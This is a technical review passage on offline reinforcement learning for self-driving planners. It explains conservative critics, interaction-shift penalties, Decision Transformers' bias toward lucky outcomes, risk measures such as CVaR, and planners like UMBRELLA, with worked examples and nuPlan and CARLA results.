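DiDrive did best in both towns, but with 100 drives each, a gap of 85% to 77% could easily be chance. Oddly, IQL succeeded more often in the town it had never driven in.

 

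In the new town, CQL kept most of its success rate but covered about 40% less ground. This fits the team's explanation that its pessimism made it overly cautious on unfamiliar roads. Overly cautious driving can score well in this test because success doesn't require progress. In lighter traffic in the new town, QGPO, another diffusion method, succeeded in 72% of drives but covered an average of only 55 metres.

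*RAPiD* (Reddy, Barua and colleagues, 2026) speeds up a diffusion planner by training a smaller network to reproduce in two steps what the original planner does in many. It also trains an IQL critic on both human drives and the original planner's drives. The full planning cycle fell from 100.91 to 18.41 milliseconds, even though the new planner generates and ranks 32 candidate paths.

On a general nuPlan test with reactive traffic, RAPiD scored 79.15 when it picked one of the 32 candidates at random and 82.13 when the critic picked. The original planner scored 82.80, so the critic recovered most of what the compression had lost. RAPiD's main gain over the original is speed. On hard scenarios with reactive traffic, it also scored lower, at 67.34 compared with 69.22.

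Generating more than 32 candidates brought no further improvement, which Reddy and colleagues link to overestimation by the critic. As in the example of the ten unlogged actions, the highest score is more likely to be an error when there are more candidates. IQL keeps unlogged actions out of the critic's training, but the planner still uses the critic to score new paths during driving.

### Familiar paths in unfamiliar combinations

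All these methods test whether the ego vehicle's own action is familiar from the driving logs. In October 2026, Selim and colleagues argued that this isn't enough in traffic. For example, a left turn at a junction and an oncoming car that keeps going are each familiar, but turning left in front of that car is not. Their planner, Interaction-Constrained Drive Policy (ICDP), penalises such combinations.

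Let $\tau_e^\beta$ be the path the human driver took, $\tau_a^\beta$ the paths the other road users took, and $\hat\tau_e$ a new path from the policy. ICDP compares how common the logged combination is with how common the new path would be alongside the same movements by everyone else:

$$\Delta_J = \log \frac{p(\tau_e^\beta, \tau_a^\beta \mid s)}{p(\hat\tau_e, \tau_a^\beta \mid s)} = \underbrace{\log \frac{p(\tau_e^\beta \mid s)}{p(\hat\tau_e \mid s)}}_{\Delta_E:\ \text{ego support}} + \underbrace{\log \frac{p(\tau_a^\beta \mid s, \tau_e^\beta)}{p(\tau_a^\beta \mid s, \hat\tau_e)}}_{\Delta_I:\ \text{interaction support}}.$$

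$\Delta_E$ measures how unusual the new path is by itself. $\Delta_I$, the interaction distribution shift, measures how much worse the other road users' movements fit the new path than the logged one.

Suppose that at one junction, drivers turned in half the recorded cases and waited in the other half. The oncoming car had slowed in 98% of the cases where they turned and kept going in 98% of the cases where they waited. Now suppose the policy proposes turning in a case where the driver waited and the oncoming car kept going. Turning is as common as waiting, so $\Delta_E = 0$, and a method that checks only the ego vehicle's path would not flag the turn. But $\Delta_I = \log(0.98/0.02) = 3.9$, because the oncoming car kept going 49 times as often when drivers waited as when they turned.

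Estimating these probabilities directly for whole paths is impractical, so ICDP trains two classifiers. The joint classifier receives the scene, an ego path and the other road users' paths, and learns to distinguish logged combinations from ones in which the policy's path replaces the driver's. The ego classifier does the same without the other road users' paths. Each outputs a score that is positive when the input looks logged. Subtracting the ego score from the joint score leaves only the part that concerns the interaction.

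If the policy proposes turning 80% of the time, perfect classifiers would give these scores for the case in which the oncoming car keeps going:

| Ego path | Joint score | Ego score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 1.59 | 0.92 | 0.67 |
| Turn | −3.69 | −0.47 | −3.22 |

The gap between 0.67 and −3.22 is 3.9, the same $\Delta_I$ as before. It would still be 3.9 if the policy proposed turning 20% of the time, because both classifiers train on the same proposals and the frequency of those proposals cancels out. The result is exact only for perfect classifiers. Real classifiers learn from the combinations in the logs, and their outputs can't reflect the presence of a child whom the logs don't record.

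The policy then maximises the average of

$$Q_{\text{LCB}} - w_1 C_E - w_2 C_I - w_3 L_{\text{BC}}, \qquad C_I = \max(0,\ \Delta_I - \epsilon_I).$$

$Q_{\text{LCB}}$ is the lower confidence bound from five critics, $C_E$ penalises unusual ego paths, and $L_{\text{BC}}$ is the cloning loss. ICDP penalises only the part of an interaction shift above $\epsilon_I$. The team set $w_1$ to 0.3 and the other two weights to 1. Both weaker and stronger support penalties lowered the score. The five critics share most of their network, which may make their estimates too similar.

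Training starts with behavior cloning and adds the reward and interaction terms after 5,000 updates. The dataset also includes 12,108 artificial recoveries, in which the car starts slightly off the human's path and rejoins it within two seconds. The nuPlan scores below come from planners with the same network and data.

| Test set | Other traffic | Cloning | Plain offline RL | ICDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
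| General | Replayed | 89.8 | 89.4 | 91.3 |
| General | Reactive | 82.4 | 83.4 | 84.3 |
| Hard | Replayed | 78.4 | 78.8 | 78.3 |
| Hard | Reactive | 68.2 | 70.1 | 72.9 |
| Random | Replayed | 92.0 | 90.7 | 93.3 |
| Random | Reactive | 82.7 | 83.0 | 86.3 |

On hard scenarios, ICDP scored 2.8 points higher than plain offline reinforcement learning when the traffic reacted, but no higher when the traffic replayed its recorded paths. That fits the idea behind the method, but on the general set the gain was larger in replayed traffic. Each score is an average over ten checkpoints, and ICDP's score on the hard reactive set varied by about 2 points between them. The comparison doesn't show how much retraining from scratch would change the results.

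Planners that use hand-written rules still do better on some of these tests. Reddy and colleagues list scores on the hard reactive set of 75.2 for PDM-Closed, a rule-based planner, and 82.0 for a diffusion planner with rule-based refinement.

On InterPlan's altered scenes, ICDP had the highest overall score of the learned planners compared, at 62.7 against 61.8 for the runner-up, Flow Planner. Its lead was larger with jaywalkers, at 51.1 against 43.6. But in scenes where the car must edge around an obstacle, such as a parked vehicle, ICDP scored 51.8 and Flow Planner 73.0. The penalty may discourage manoeuvres that are rare in the logs, though the team didn't test that explanation.

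The team also ran ICDP on a full-size truck on a snow-covered test track, where it followed other vehicles, dealt with overtaking and drove round bends. The paper reports these trials only qualitatively, with no failure rate and no comparison with another planner. The trials show that the planner can run on a real truck, but not that it is safer than other planners.

### The case against explicit conservatism

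Ni, Derman and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, a paper first released in December 2025, question whether offline learning needs these penalties at all. They describe conservatism as preparing for the worst world that is consistent with the data:

$$\max_\pi \min_{m} J(\pi, m) \qquad \text{versus} \qquad \max_\pi \mathbb{E}_{m}\left[J(\pi, m)\right].$$

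Here $m$ is a possible model of the world and $J$ is the policy's return in it. The Bayesian alternative on the right maximises the average return over plausible models. It also gives the policy a memory, so it can infer which world it is in and adapt.

Their illustration is a choice between two slot machines. The data cover only the first, which pays out half the time. With a large enough uncertainty penalty, a policy always plays the first machine, however good the second is. A Bayesian policy tries the second machine for a while and then keeps playing whichever is better. For example, suppose the second pays out either 90% or 10% of the time, with equal probability, and ten tries are enough to tell which. Over 100 plays, the Bayesian policy wins 90 times in the good case and 46 in the bad one, for an average of 68, compared with 50 for the conservative policy.

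Without penalties, the team's algorithm, NEUBAY, needs another way to control overestimation. It trains 100 models of the world and uses them to simulate very long runs, often of 64 to 512 steps, on which it trains the policy. Long runs reduce overestimation because they rely less on the critic. With a discount factor of 0.99, the critic's estimate has a weight of 95% after 5 steps but only 8% after 256. NEUBAY still uses uncertainty to decide when to end a run, which it does when the models' predictions differ more than they ever do on the logged data. When the team ended runs much earlier, overestimation returned and the average score on one group of tasks fell from 80.1 to 22.5.

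The evidence is mixed. NEUBAY had the best average score on 7 of 33 datasets, and three of those gains were statistically significant. It averaged 80.1 on simulated walking and running, compared with 83.6 for the best conservative method. It scored 28.8 on maze navigation, compared with 64.9 for the best competing model-based method.

NEUBAY's performance depended heavily on the kind of data. It was among the best methods on 5 of 11 low-quality datasets and 5 of 7 medium-quality datasets with moderate coverage, but on only 3 of 15 medium-quality datasets with narrow coverage. Adding a small penalty barely changed its average score on walking and running tasks, and a penalty 25 times larger lowered it from 80.1 to 73.1. On one dataset with narrow coverage, however, a penalty nearly doubled the score, from 54.2 to 105.8.

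This is good evidence that heavy penalties can hurt, but it only weakly supports removing them from a driving planner. NEUBAY did worst on data with narrow coverage, and human driving logs have narrow coverage. At ten steps per second, a run of 256 steps lasts over 25 seconds, while a Waymo snippet lasts nine. Predicting what other drivers will do for that long is also much harder than predicting how a robot's legs will move. Ni and colleagues tuned two settings for each dataset by testing in the real task, which is common in this field, but a team with only driving logs can't do that.

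The slot machine example also assumes that a bad try does little harm. A car can't learn whether oncoming vehicles yield by repeatedly pulling out in front of them. A Bayesian policy would also avoid this if enough of its models predicted a crash, but models trained on logs without crashes may not predict one. The team ran no driving tests and suggests restoring the penalties where safety matters. Adapting from safe observations, such as waiting a moment to check whether the other car slows, carries over best to driving.

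### Why staying near the data is not caution

A conservative estimate is unlikely to be too high, whereas cautious driving means slowing down and leaving room. A conservative objective produces cautious driving only if the recorded drivers were cautious in the relevant scenes and the log contains enough examples of that caution.

Emergency braking is the clearest counterexample. Good drivers rarely need it, so it is rare in the logs. Suppose the logged drivers always steered around stopped cars in good time, and the critic assigns a value of 2 to steering and 5 to an emergency stop. The CQL penalty is again 3.05, but it now lowers the value of stopping and raises the value of steering, regardless of which action is safer.

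The parked van raises a similar problem because the penalty works against the slower, less common speed. If 10% of drivers pass the van at 5 m/s and 90% at 12 m/s, the deduction in the CQL proof is $9\alpha$ for always driving at 5 m/s and $0.11\alpha$ for always driving at 12 m/s. Training can still favor the slower speed if its reward is high enough.

ICDP's interaction penalty is also the same for cautious and dangerous actions that are equally rare. In the junction example, waiting while the oncoming car slows is as rare as turning while it keeps going, so both have an interaction shift of 3.9. Only the reward reflects that waiting wastes a few seconds while turning may cause a crash, and the logs may contain no crash from which the critic could learn the difference.

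Dangerous habits can be common in the logs. If most recorded drivers follow the car ahead too closely, none of these methods penalises the planner for doing the same. Nor do they penalise a left turn that appears often in the logs but occasionally ends badly.

An engineer can check for this before any road test by using scenes with an obstacle ahead. In each scene, the engineer compares the critic's value for a full stop with its value for carrying on, with and without the conservative penalty. If the penalty reverses which value is higher, the dataset needs more examples of hard stops, which a simulator can supply.

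## Training sequence models without rewarding luck

Conservative methods keep the critic and try to limit its errors. A sequence model can do without a critic altogether. The best-known example is the Decision Transformer, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2021. As *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes, it treats each recorded drive as a sequence with three items per step: the return-to-go, the state and the action. The return-to-go is the total reward collected from that step to the end of the drive,

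$$\hat R_t = r_t + r_{t+1} + \dots + r_T.$$

The model learns to predict each action from the recent history and the return-to-go, so training is behaviour cloning with one extra input. On the road, an engineer requests a high return, and the model outputs the action that usually came before such a return in the log. After each step, the system subtracts the reward just received from the requested return, so a request of 100 becomes 98 if the first step earned 2.

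The Decision Transformer has no critic that could overestimate the value of a swerve no driver tried. On simulated walking and running tasks, it averaged 74.7, compared with 54.2 for CQL and 47.7 for cloning. But those tasks are close to deterministic, while in traffic the same action in the same state can lead to very different results.

### The lucky left turn

Suppose turning left now returns 10 if the oncoming car yields, which it does 80% of the time, and −50 if it doesn't. The average is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 50 = −2. Waiting always returns 3. A critic with enough examples of both outcomes would prefer to wait. A Decision Transformer asked for a return of 10 turns, because only turning ever earned 10. It has learned

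$$p(a \mid s, R) = \frac{p(R \mid s, a)\, \pi_\beta(a \mid s)}{p(R \mid s)},$$

which equals 1 for turning when $R = 10$. It would still equal 1 if the oncoming car yielded only one time in a hundred.

In *You Can't Count on Luck*, Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022) showed that more data doesn't fix this failure. On a simplified version of the puzzle game 2048, a return-conditioned model did no better with 5 million frames than with 5% of them. They also proved that such a model can reliably achieve a requested outcome only if knowing the outcome gives no extra help in predicting what the environment does next. The return doesn't meet this condition in the left turn, because the other car yielded in every recorded turn that returned 10 but yields 80% of the time on the road.

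Requesting a return of 3 would make the model wait. But at another junction, the oncoming car may be so far away that turning always returns 10, and the same request would make the model wait unnecessarily. The right request depends on the scene, and working it out is much of the planning problem.

Villaflor, Huang and colleagues demonstrated this with a simple driving test in *Addressing Optimism Bias in Sequence Modeling for Reinforcement Learning* (2022). The ego vehicle follows a car that brakes hard at the last moment in half the runs and speeds away in the other half. The reward is the distance travelled, minus 100 for a crash. When they requested the highest return in the dataset, the Decision Transformer crashed every time the other car braked. When they requested the average return of the best recorded controller, it never crashed, but it hung back even when the road was clear and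 averaged 68.9, compared with 78.6 for that controller. Tuning the requested return by hand raised the Decision Transformer's average to 73.4, but a team with only logs would struggle to find the right value.

Requesting safety separately from return doesn't solve the problem either. In *Safety-aware Causal Representation for Trustworthy Offline Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving*, Lin, Ding and colleagues (2023) condition their planner on a return and on a safety cost that covers collisions, leaving the road and speeding. In the left-turn example, requesting a return of 10 and a cost of zero still selects turning, because every lucky turn also had a cost of zero.

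### Relabelling the recorded drives

Paster and colleagues propose a remedy, ESPER, which replaces each drive's return with the average return of drives in which the driver behaved similarly. A network first sorts the drives into clusters. Training rewards clusters that help predict the driver's actions and penalises those that help a second network predict what the environment does next. In the left-turn example, the network should therefore put all the turns in one cluster, because separating the lucky ones would reveal how the other driver responded. ESPER then labels every turn −2 and every wait 3, and trains a Decision Transformer on the new labels. Requesting the highest return, now 3, makes the model wait.

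On the 2048 task, ESPER won 81% of games, compared with 57% for ordinary return conditioning and 70% for CQL. However, ESPER's clustering is sensitive to its settings and needs a decent model of the environment, which is hard to learn for traffic.

*How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?* (2025) addresses another limit of these models by labeling each action with the return from taking it and then making the best later choices that the data support. A planner trained on these labels could combine one driver's good approach to a junction with another driver's good exit.

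A simpler label comes from Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, which studies the practice of imitating only successful drives. Russo rescales returns to lie between 0 and 1 and uses the result as the probability that a drive counts as a success. If −50 becomes 0 and 10 becomes 1, the return of 3 for waiting becomes 0.88. Turns then count as successes 80% of the time and waits 88% of the time. If half the recorded drivers turned, a policy that imitates the successes turns with probability

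$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.80}{0.5 \times 0.80 + 0.5 \times 0.88} \approx 0.475.$$

This raises the average return only slightly, from 0.5 to about 0.6, whereas always waiting would give 3. Russo proved that exactly imitating successes labelled this way never lowers the average return, and that it barely changes the policy when the actions have similar success rates. Repeating the step would help, but each repeat needs new drives from the updated policy, which offline training doesn't have.

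A common shortcut is to count any drive whose return exceeds a fixed threshold as a success. With a threshold of 5, the policy would turn every time and average −2. Russo simulated a choice among 100 options and found that moderately high thresholds improved the policy faster than the rescaled label did, while very high ones favoured options with low average returns and occasional large ones.

This relabelling cannot add outcomes that the log lacks. If no recorded turn ended in a crash, the average for turning is 10, and a policy trained with ESPER also turns.

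### Searching over other drivers' responses

Some sequence models also predict what the surrounding traffic will do. The Trajectory Transformer predicts whole drives, searches for the one with the highest return and takes its first action. This search has the same bias, because the best predicted drive is one in which the other car happens to yield.

Villaflor's team fixed this by training separate models for the ego vehicle and for everything else. Their planner, SPLT, represents each side's behaviour with up to four on-off variables. That gives at most 16 ego behaviours and 16 responses, or 256 possible futures, which a graphics processor can evaluate together. SPLT then chooses

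$$\max_i \min_j \hat R_{ij},$$

where $\hat R_{ij}$ is the predicted return when the ego vehicle follows behaviour $i$ and the traffic responds in way $j$. The worst result of turning is −50 and the worst result of waiting is 3, so the car waits. In the braking test, SPLT never crashed and averaged 78.5, almost the same as the best recorded controller.

SPLT's advantage was smaller in CARLA. On routes from the CARLA Leaderboard, a public driving benchmark, SPLT scored 68.5 and cloning 51.7, but a Decision Transformer with a hand-tuned target return scored 70.4. On the NoCrash test, SPLT succeeded in 96.3% of drives and IQL in 99.0%. IQL's critic averages over outcomes, so IQL doesn't need a separate fix for luck.

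SPLT's rule also ignores how likely each response is. If the oncoming car yielded 999 times in 1,000, the average return from turning would be 9.94, but SPLT would still wait if its traffic model generated the one bad response. In *Scalable Decision-Making in Stochastic Environments through Learned Temporal Abstraction*, Luo, Pettet and colleagues (2025) average over the predicted outcomes instead. They also don't give the return to the network that encodes the actions. If they did, the network might encode "a turn that earned 10" and "a turn that lost 50" as two different actions, and the planner would choose the first. Their planner outperformed the Trajectory Transformer, CQL and IQL on simulated robots with random dynamics, but they didn't test it on driving.

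*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Games via Sequence Modeling* (Tang, Cheng and Kumar, 2025) presents another method, which assumes the worst about an opponent's choices and averages over everything else. In one of the paper's games, a safe action always gives a reward of 8. After the opponent's best reply, a riskier action gives 5 with a probability of 90% and 15 otherwise, for an average of 6. An earlier worst-case method wrongly favored the riskier action because of the rare 15, while the new method identifies the safe action as better.

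To use this in traffic, an engineer would have to decide whether to treat the other driver's yielding as a choice, which makes the turn worth −50, or as chance, which makes it worth −2. Tang and colleagues tested it on only five small games, with data that covered every possible sequence of play, while driving logs cover far less of what can happen in traffic.

### How UNREST separates choices from chance

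*Uncertainty-Aware Decision Transformer for Stochastic Driving Environments* (Li, Nie and colleagues, 2023) introduces UNREST, which is designed to find the moments when chance strongly affects the return and to ignore the return at those moments. It does this without modeling the traffic.

The method starts with two return predictors, each an ensemble of five networks. One predicts the remaining return from the history up to the car's last action. The other also receives the observation that followed. If the new observation changes the prediction a lot, something outside the car's control mattered. UNREST measures the change with the KL divergence,

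$$u_t = D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(R_t \mid \text{history}, s_t)\,\|\,p(R_t \mid \text{history})\big).$$

Suppose the car has just pulled out to turn left. Before the other driver responds, the return has a mean of −2 and a standard deviation of 24. Once the other car yields, the second predictor expects 10, with a standard deviation of, say, 0.5. If both predictions are bell curves, the divergence is

$$\ln\frac{24}{0.5} + \frac{0.5^2 + 12^2}{2 \times 24^2} - \frac12 \approx 3.5.$$

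If the other car doesn't yield, the divergence is about 5.4. If the ego vehicle waits, both predictions are 3 and the divergence is close to zero. Li and colleagues set the divergence threshold at 3, although most divergences in their data were below 0.0001.

UNREST next splits each recorded drive into certain and uncertain parts. An uncertain part begins when the divergence exceeds the threshold and lasts at least 20 steps, or two seconds, so that the label doesn't switch on and off at a junction. In the certain parts, UNREST replaces the return-to-go with the reward collected before the next uncertain part and the number of steps until then. A driver 40 steps from a junction gets credit for those 40 steps, but not for what the oncoming car did later. In the uncertain parts, UNREST replaces the return with a blank marker, and the model learns to copy the driver.

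While driving, UNREST finds the five logged observations most similar to the current one and averages their divergences. If the average is above the threshold, UNREST gives the model the blank marker, and the model imitates the logged driving. Otherwise, UNREST sets the target return for the next ten seconds to the 70th percentile of the returns predicted by another model. Aiming for an above-average return is less risky in these low-divergence situations because chance has little influence on the return.

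If the divergence rises only after the other driver responds, the split puts the decision to pull out in a certain part, and its shortened return leaves out the crash. Li's plots show the divergence rising as the car approaches a junction, which should usually prevent this. The measure also covers only aleatoric uncertainty, so a scene with an unfamiliar tram could get a low score even if the five nearest observations are nothing like it.

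### The CARLA results

Li and colleagues trained on 30 hours of driving by CARLA's rule-based Autopilot. They gave the other vehicles random speeds and visibility ranges that the ego vehicle couldn't observe. The table gives averages over three random seeds, and all columns except the last are for a town in the training data. A higher infraction score means fewer violations.

| Planner | Driving score | Route completed | Infraction score | Driving score, new town |
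|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 51.9 | 79.7% | 54.5 | 45.6 |
| CQL | 55.0 | 80.5% | 62.4 | 50.7 |
| IQL | 55.9 | 77.2% | 68.4 | 52.2 |
| Decision Transformer | 55.2 | 82.6% | 57.4 | 47.6 |
| ESPER | 54.8 | 77.3% | 56.2 | 51.2 |
| Trajectory Transformer | 58.3 | 78.4% | 63.6 | 54.8 |
| SPLT | 57.8 | 36.7% | 73.9 | 56.4 |
| UNREST | 63.5 | 83.8% | 70.2 | 62.9 |
| Autopilot (the expert) | 74.0 | 84.2% | 82.8 | 75.3 |

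In 2023, UNREST scored higher than the other learned planners but well below the expert it learned from. It led the Trajectory Transformer by 5.2 points in the training town, but both scores varied by about 3 points between seeds, so the evidence for an improvement is moderate. Some of the gain comes from shorter returns alone. A version that cut every drive at a fixed 100 steps scored 59.2, about halfway between the Decision Transformer and UNREST.

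In Li's test, SPLT had the best infraction score of the learned planners but completed only 36.7% of its routes, because it often stood still. It completed 94.6% in Villaflor's Leaderboard test. The less predictable traffic in Li's test may explain the difference, but Li's team also ran SPLT with its default settings, which may not have suited the new test.

CARLA's standard driving score multiplies route completion by a penalty for infractions, so it can't be higher than route completion. SPLT's score of 57.8 is higher than its completion rate of 36.7%, so Li and colleagues must have calculated it differently. Their scores can be compared with each other but not with CARLA scores from other papers.

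### Imitation at the hardest moments

UNREST stops using the reward at the moments it flags, which are typically at junctions and traffic lights, where good decisions matter most. There it can only drive as well as the recorded driver. That may be acceptable if the drivers were careful and the log shows what they were reacting to. If the log doesn't show this, UNREST has the usual problems of cloning. Because it trains on squared error, it would average the drivers' different speeds, as cloning did past the parked van.

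Li and colleagues tried giving more weight to the better actions in the uncertain parts. The driving score rose from 63.5 to 64.2 in the training town and from 62.9 to 63.8 in the new one. These gains are too small to separate from random variation, but they fit the team's explanation that Autopilot's actions weren't always good. Flagging too many moments also makes the driving worse. When the team replaced the similarity check with a simple rule based on features such as the distance to a traffic light, route completion fell from 83.8% to 43.8%.

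By contrast, a more recent driving method gives uncertain moments more weight in training. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *An Uncertainty-Weighted Decision Transformer for Navigation in Dense, Complex Driving Scenarios*, first train an ordinary Decision Transformer and measure the uncertainty in its choice among five manoeuvres at each step. They then train an identical network on the same data, giving the most uncertain steps about 1.3 times the weight of the least uncertain ones.

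In a simulated roundabout, the new network collided in 1.25% of runs, compared with 6% for the ordinary Decision Transformer, 41% for cloning and 49% for CQL. The Decision Transformer is the most useful comparison because the clone drove at about 8 m/s and never reached the exit. The algorithm uses uncertainty only during training, although the paper's conclusion describes the planner as driving more cautiously when it is uncertain.

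Zhang and colleagues still condition on the full return, so their method rewards luck. Their data came from 5,400 drives by a planner that searches ahead for good moves, so they probably contain few lucky gambles. Logs from drivers who take more chances would be a harder test.

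## Choosing actions pessimistically while driving

Conservative training makes the policy cautious before it drives. A planner can also apply caution at each decision by comparing several estimates of an action's value and giving more weight to the lower ones. Engineers can then adjust the car's caution without retraining any networks, but the car has to do more computation in every planning cycle.

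### Five critics and one decision

The five critics valued "turn now" at 10, 10, 9, 8 and −10. If, for simplicity, they all value waiting at 3, the car's decision depends on how the planner combines the values for turning.

| Rule | Value of turning | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 5.4 | Turn |
| Worst model | −10 | Wait |
| Average of the worst two | −1 | Wait |
| Lower confidence bound, k = 0.25 | 3.5 | Turn |
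| Lower confidence bound, k = 1 | −2.3 | Wait |

With the lower confidence bound, the decision changes at a $k$ of about 0.31, because 5.4 − 0.31 × 7.7 is about 3.

The worst-model rule finds the lowest estimate for each action and picks the action whose lowest estimate is highest:

$$\max_a \min_i Q_i(s,a).$$

A drawback is that the rule gets more cautious as engineers add networks. If the estimates have bell-shaped errors with a standard deviation of 2, the lowest of five is on average 2.3 below the true value, and the lowest of 50 is 4.5 below. The average of the lowest fifth instead levels off at about 2.8 below the true value as the ensemble grows.

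The lower confidence bound has a different flaw. It also penalises an action when some critics' estimates are unusually high. Suppose the five critics' estimates for another action are 4, 4, 4, 4 and 24. The mean and the standard deviation are both 8, so with $k = 1$ the action scores 0 and the car waits, even though every critic's estimate is higher for the action than for waiting. Under the worst-model rule, the action scores 4 and the car takes it.

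### Conditional value at risk

The average of the worst two values is an example of conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure that comes from finance. *Barrier Function Conformal Safety Clearance Certification with CVaR for Driving Trajectory Selection* (2026) uses this definition:

$$\text{CVaR}_\beta(M) = \frac{1}{\beta}\int_0^\beta F_M^{-1}(u)\, du.$$

Here $M$ is the uncertain quantity, such as the return, and $F_M^{-1}(u)$ is the value that $M$ falls below with probability $u$. CVaR is the average over the worst fraction $\beta$ of the possibilities. At $\beta = 1$ it equals the mean, and as $\beta$ approaches zero it approaches the worst case. With five equally weighted critics, $\beta = 0.4$ gives the average of the worst two. In the left-turn example, the car waits whenever $\beta$ is below about 0.66.

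Applying CVaR to the estimates of several critics addresses epistemic uncertainty, as do the worst-model rule and the lower confidence bound. To address aleatoric uncertainty, a planner has to apply CVaR to the possible outcomes of a single action.

Suppose the oncoming car yields 95% of the time, in which case turning returns 10, and otherwise turning returns −50. The average is 7. If all five critics have learned this average correctly, they agree, and every rule in the table above makes the car turn. But the worst 10% of outcomes are half crashes and half successful turns, so the CVaR at $\beta = 0.1$ is

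$$\frac{0.05 \times (-50) + 0.05 \times 10}{0.1} = -20,$$

and the car waits. On the other hand, if the log contains no crashes, a critic may predict a return of 10 every time. The CVaR of its predictions is then 10 at any $\beta$, and only disagreement from other critics could make the car wait.

Value at risk, a related measure, uses only the outcome at the edge of the tail. In this example, crashes make up only 5% of outcomes, so the 10% value at risk is 10 and does not reflect them. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026) compares the mean, the worst case, value at risk and CVaR in a scene with a pedestrian. The preferred path depends on the measure and on the level of risk the engineer accepts. Value at risk reproduces one of the worst-case measure's preferences only when set above the 99.9% level.

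An ordinary critic outputs only an average, so computing CVaR over outcomes requires a critic that predicts a distribution, usually as a list of quantiles. Engineers train each quantile with a lopsided penalty called the pinball loss. For the 10% quantile, this loss penalises a prediction that is too high nine times as much as one that is too low by the same amount, so it is smallest when 10% of outcomes fall below the prediction.

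A planner can handle both epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty by training several critics that each predict a distribution. *Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2026) computes a CVaR from each critic and uses the variance of these values across the critics as one measure of epistemic uncertainty. It measures aleatoric uncertainty as the variance among the bad outcomes of the chosen action.

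This approach also fails when the critics share a mistake. *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* (2026) tries to keep its critics different by training each on its own sample of the data and adding the output of a fixed, randomly initialised network to each. Training cancels out this random output only where data are plentiful. The critics therefore disagree where data are scarce, but they may all still fail to predict the crash.

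### How UMBRELLA plans

UMBRELLA, which Diehl and colleagues introduced in 2021, is an early planner that represents both kinds of uncertainty and learns entirely from logs. It has three learned parts: a cloned policy, a model of how traffic responds to the ego vehicle's actions, and a value network. In each planning cycle it does the following:

1. The cloned policy suggests an action, and the planner adds some random variation.
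2. The model predicts the next scene and the reward, given that action and a draw of the latent variable for the other drivers' behaviour.
3. The planner repeats these steps up to a fixed horizon with the same draw.
4. The value network estimates the return after the horizon, and the planner adds this to the predicted rewards.
5. After simulating many plans in this way, the planner averages their actions, giving more weight to plans with higher returns.
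6. The car carries out the first action, observes the result and plans again.

If plan $n$ has a predicted return of $R_n$ and contains action $a_t^{(n)}$ at step $t$, the averaged action is

$$\bar a_t = \frac{\sum_n e^{\kappa R_n}\, a_t^{(n)}}{\sum_n e^{\kappa R_n}}.$$

The setting $\kappa$ controls how much more weight plans with higher returns get. With $\kappa = 1$, if one plan has a return of 5 and another has a return of 4, the first gets 73% of the weight.

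Averaging smooths out random variation between similar plans, but it is dangerous when the plans belong to different manoeuvres. Suppose a van has stopped in the middle of a wide road. If half the plans steer around it to the left and half to the right, with equal returns, their average goes straight into the van. At a junction, the average of accelerating through a gap at 2 m/s² and braking at 2 m/s² is to hold the current speed, which may be worse than either. A larger $\kappa$ helps only if one manoeuvre has a clearly higher return. A safer design would group the plans by manoeuvre and average only within the best group, or carry out the single best plan.

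UMBRELLA reduces this danger because its plans are variations on what one cloned policy suggests, so they usually involve the same manoeuvre. But if the cloned policy suggests pulling out, the planner may not generate any plan that waits, and then it can't choose to wait, however good its value estimates are.

Return weighting can also reward luck, as in the Decision Transformer. Suppose a planner tries each plan in only one sampled future. A turn has a return of 10 if the oncoming car happens to yield, and waiting has a return of 3. With $\kappa = 1$, the lucky turn gets about 1,100 times the weight of waiting, and turns with a return of −50 get almost none. To avoid this, the planner has to compute the average or CVaR of each plan's returns over many futures before applying the weights.

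### What the pessimistic version does

Diehl and colleagues also tested a pessimistic version, UMBRELLA-P. It adds up the returns that each ensemble member predicts for its plans, finds the member with the lowest total, and plans using only that member. This is a different rule from choosing the action with the best worst case, as a small example shows. Suppose two members evaluate the same three plans:

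| Plan | Member A | Member B | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn now | 4 | −10 | −10 |
| Wait | 1 | 9 | 1 |
| Wait and edge forward | 1 | 9 | 1 |
| Total | 6 | 8 | |

Member A has the lower total, so UMBRELLA-P uses only member A's predictions, which are more pessimistic overall but more optimistic about the turn. With $\kappa = 1$, turning gets 91% of the weight, even though member B predicts a crash. Under the worst-case rule, the car would wait.

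The team's tests used only two ensemble members, so the pessimistic version relied on whichever of the two networks predicted the worse outcome overall. The comparison below gives success rates and includes MBOP, an otherwise identical planner with a deterministic traffic model. In the CARLA left turn, the starting positions were either similar to those in the training data or unfamiliar.

| Planner | NGSIM motorway | CARLA, familiar starts | CARLA, unfamiliar starts |
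|---|---|---|---|
| MBOP | 50% | 27% | 20% |
| UMBRELLA | 60% | 63% | 43% |
| UMBRELLA-P | 53% | 50% | 53% |

Predicting several futures has the clearest benefit. UMBRELLA succeeded more than twice as often as MBOP in the left turn, where the outcome depends on what the oncoming driver does. The evidence for pessimism is much weaker. UMBRELLA-P did better from unfamiliar starts and worse from familiar ones, as expected of a method that guards against lack of data. But each test had only 30 scenarios, so its lead from unfamiliar starts amounts to three runs.

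The team also searched for good settings during evaluation, which tends to inflate the results. The planner didn't run in real time, and none of the success rates is close to what a car would need on a public road.

### Hit from behind on the motorway

Many of the pessimistic version's failures on NGSIM were the rear-end collisions with replayed cars mentioned earlier.

Suppose the ego vehicle and the car behind are both travelling at 10 m/s with a 10-metre gap. The human driver kept that speed, but the planner slows to 8 m/s. The simulator still replays the car behind at 10 m/s, so that car closes the gap at 2 m/s and hits the ego vehicle five seconds later. The replay causes this kind of collision, which a real driver could avoid by slowing at just 0.2 m/s², little more than lifting a foot off the accelerator.

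Not every rear-end collision in simulation is caused by replay, though. If the ego vehicle brakes at 6 m/s² from 10 m/s, it stops in about 8 metres. A driver 10 metres behind at the same speed who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes equally hard needs about 23 metres but has only about 18. A planner that brakes hard for nonexistent dangers would cause such crashes in real traffic too.

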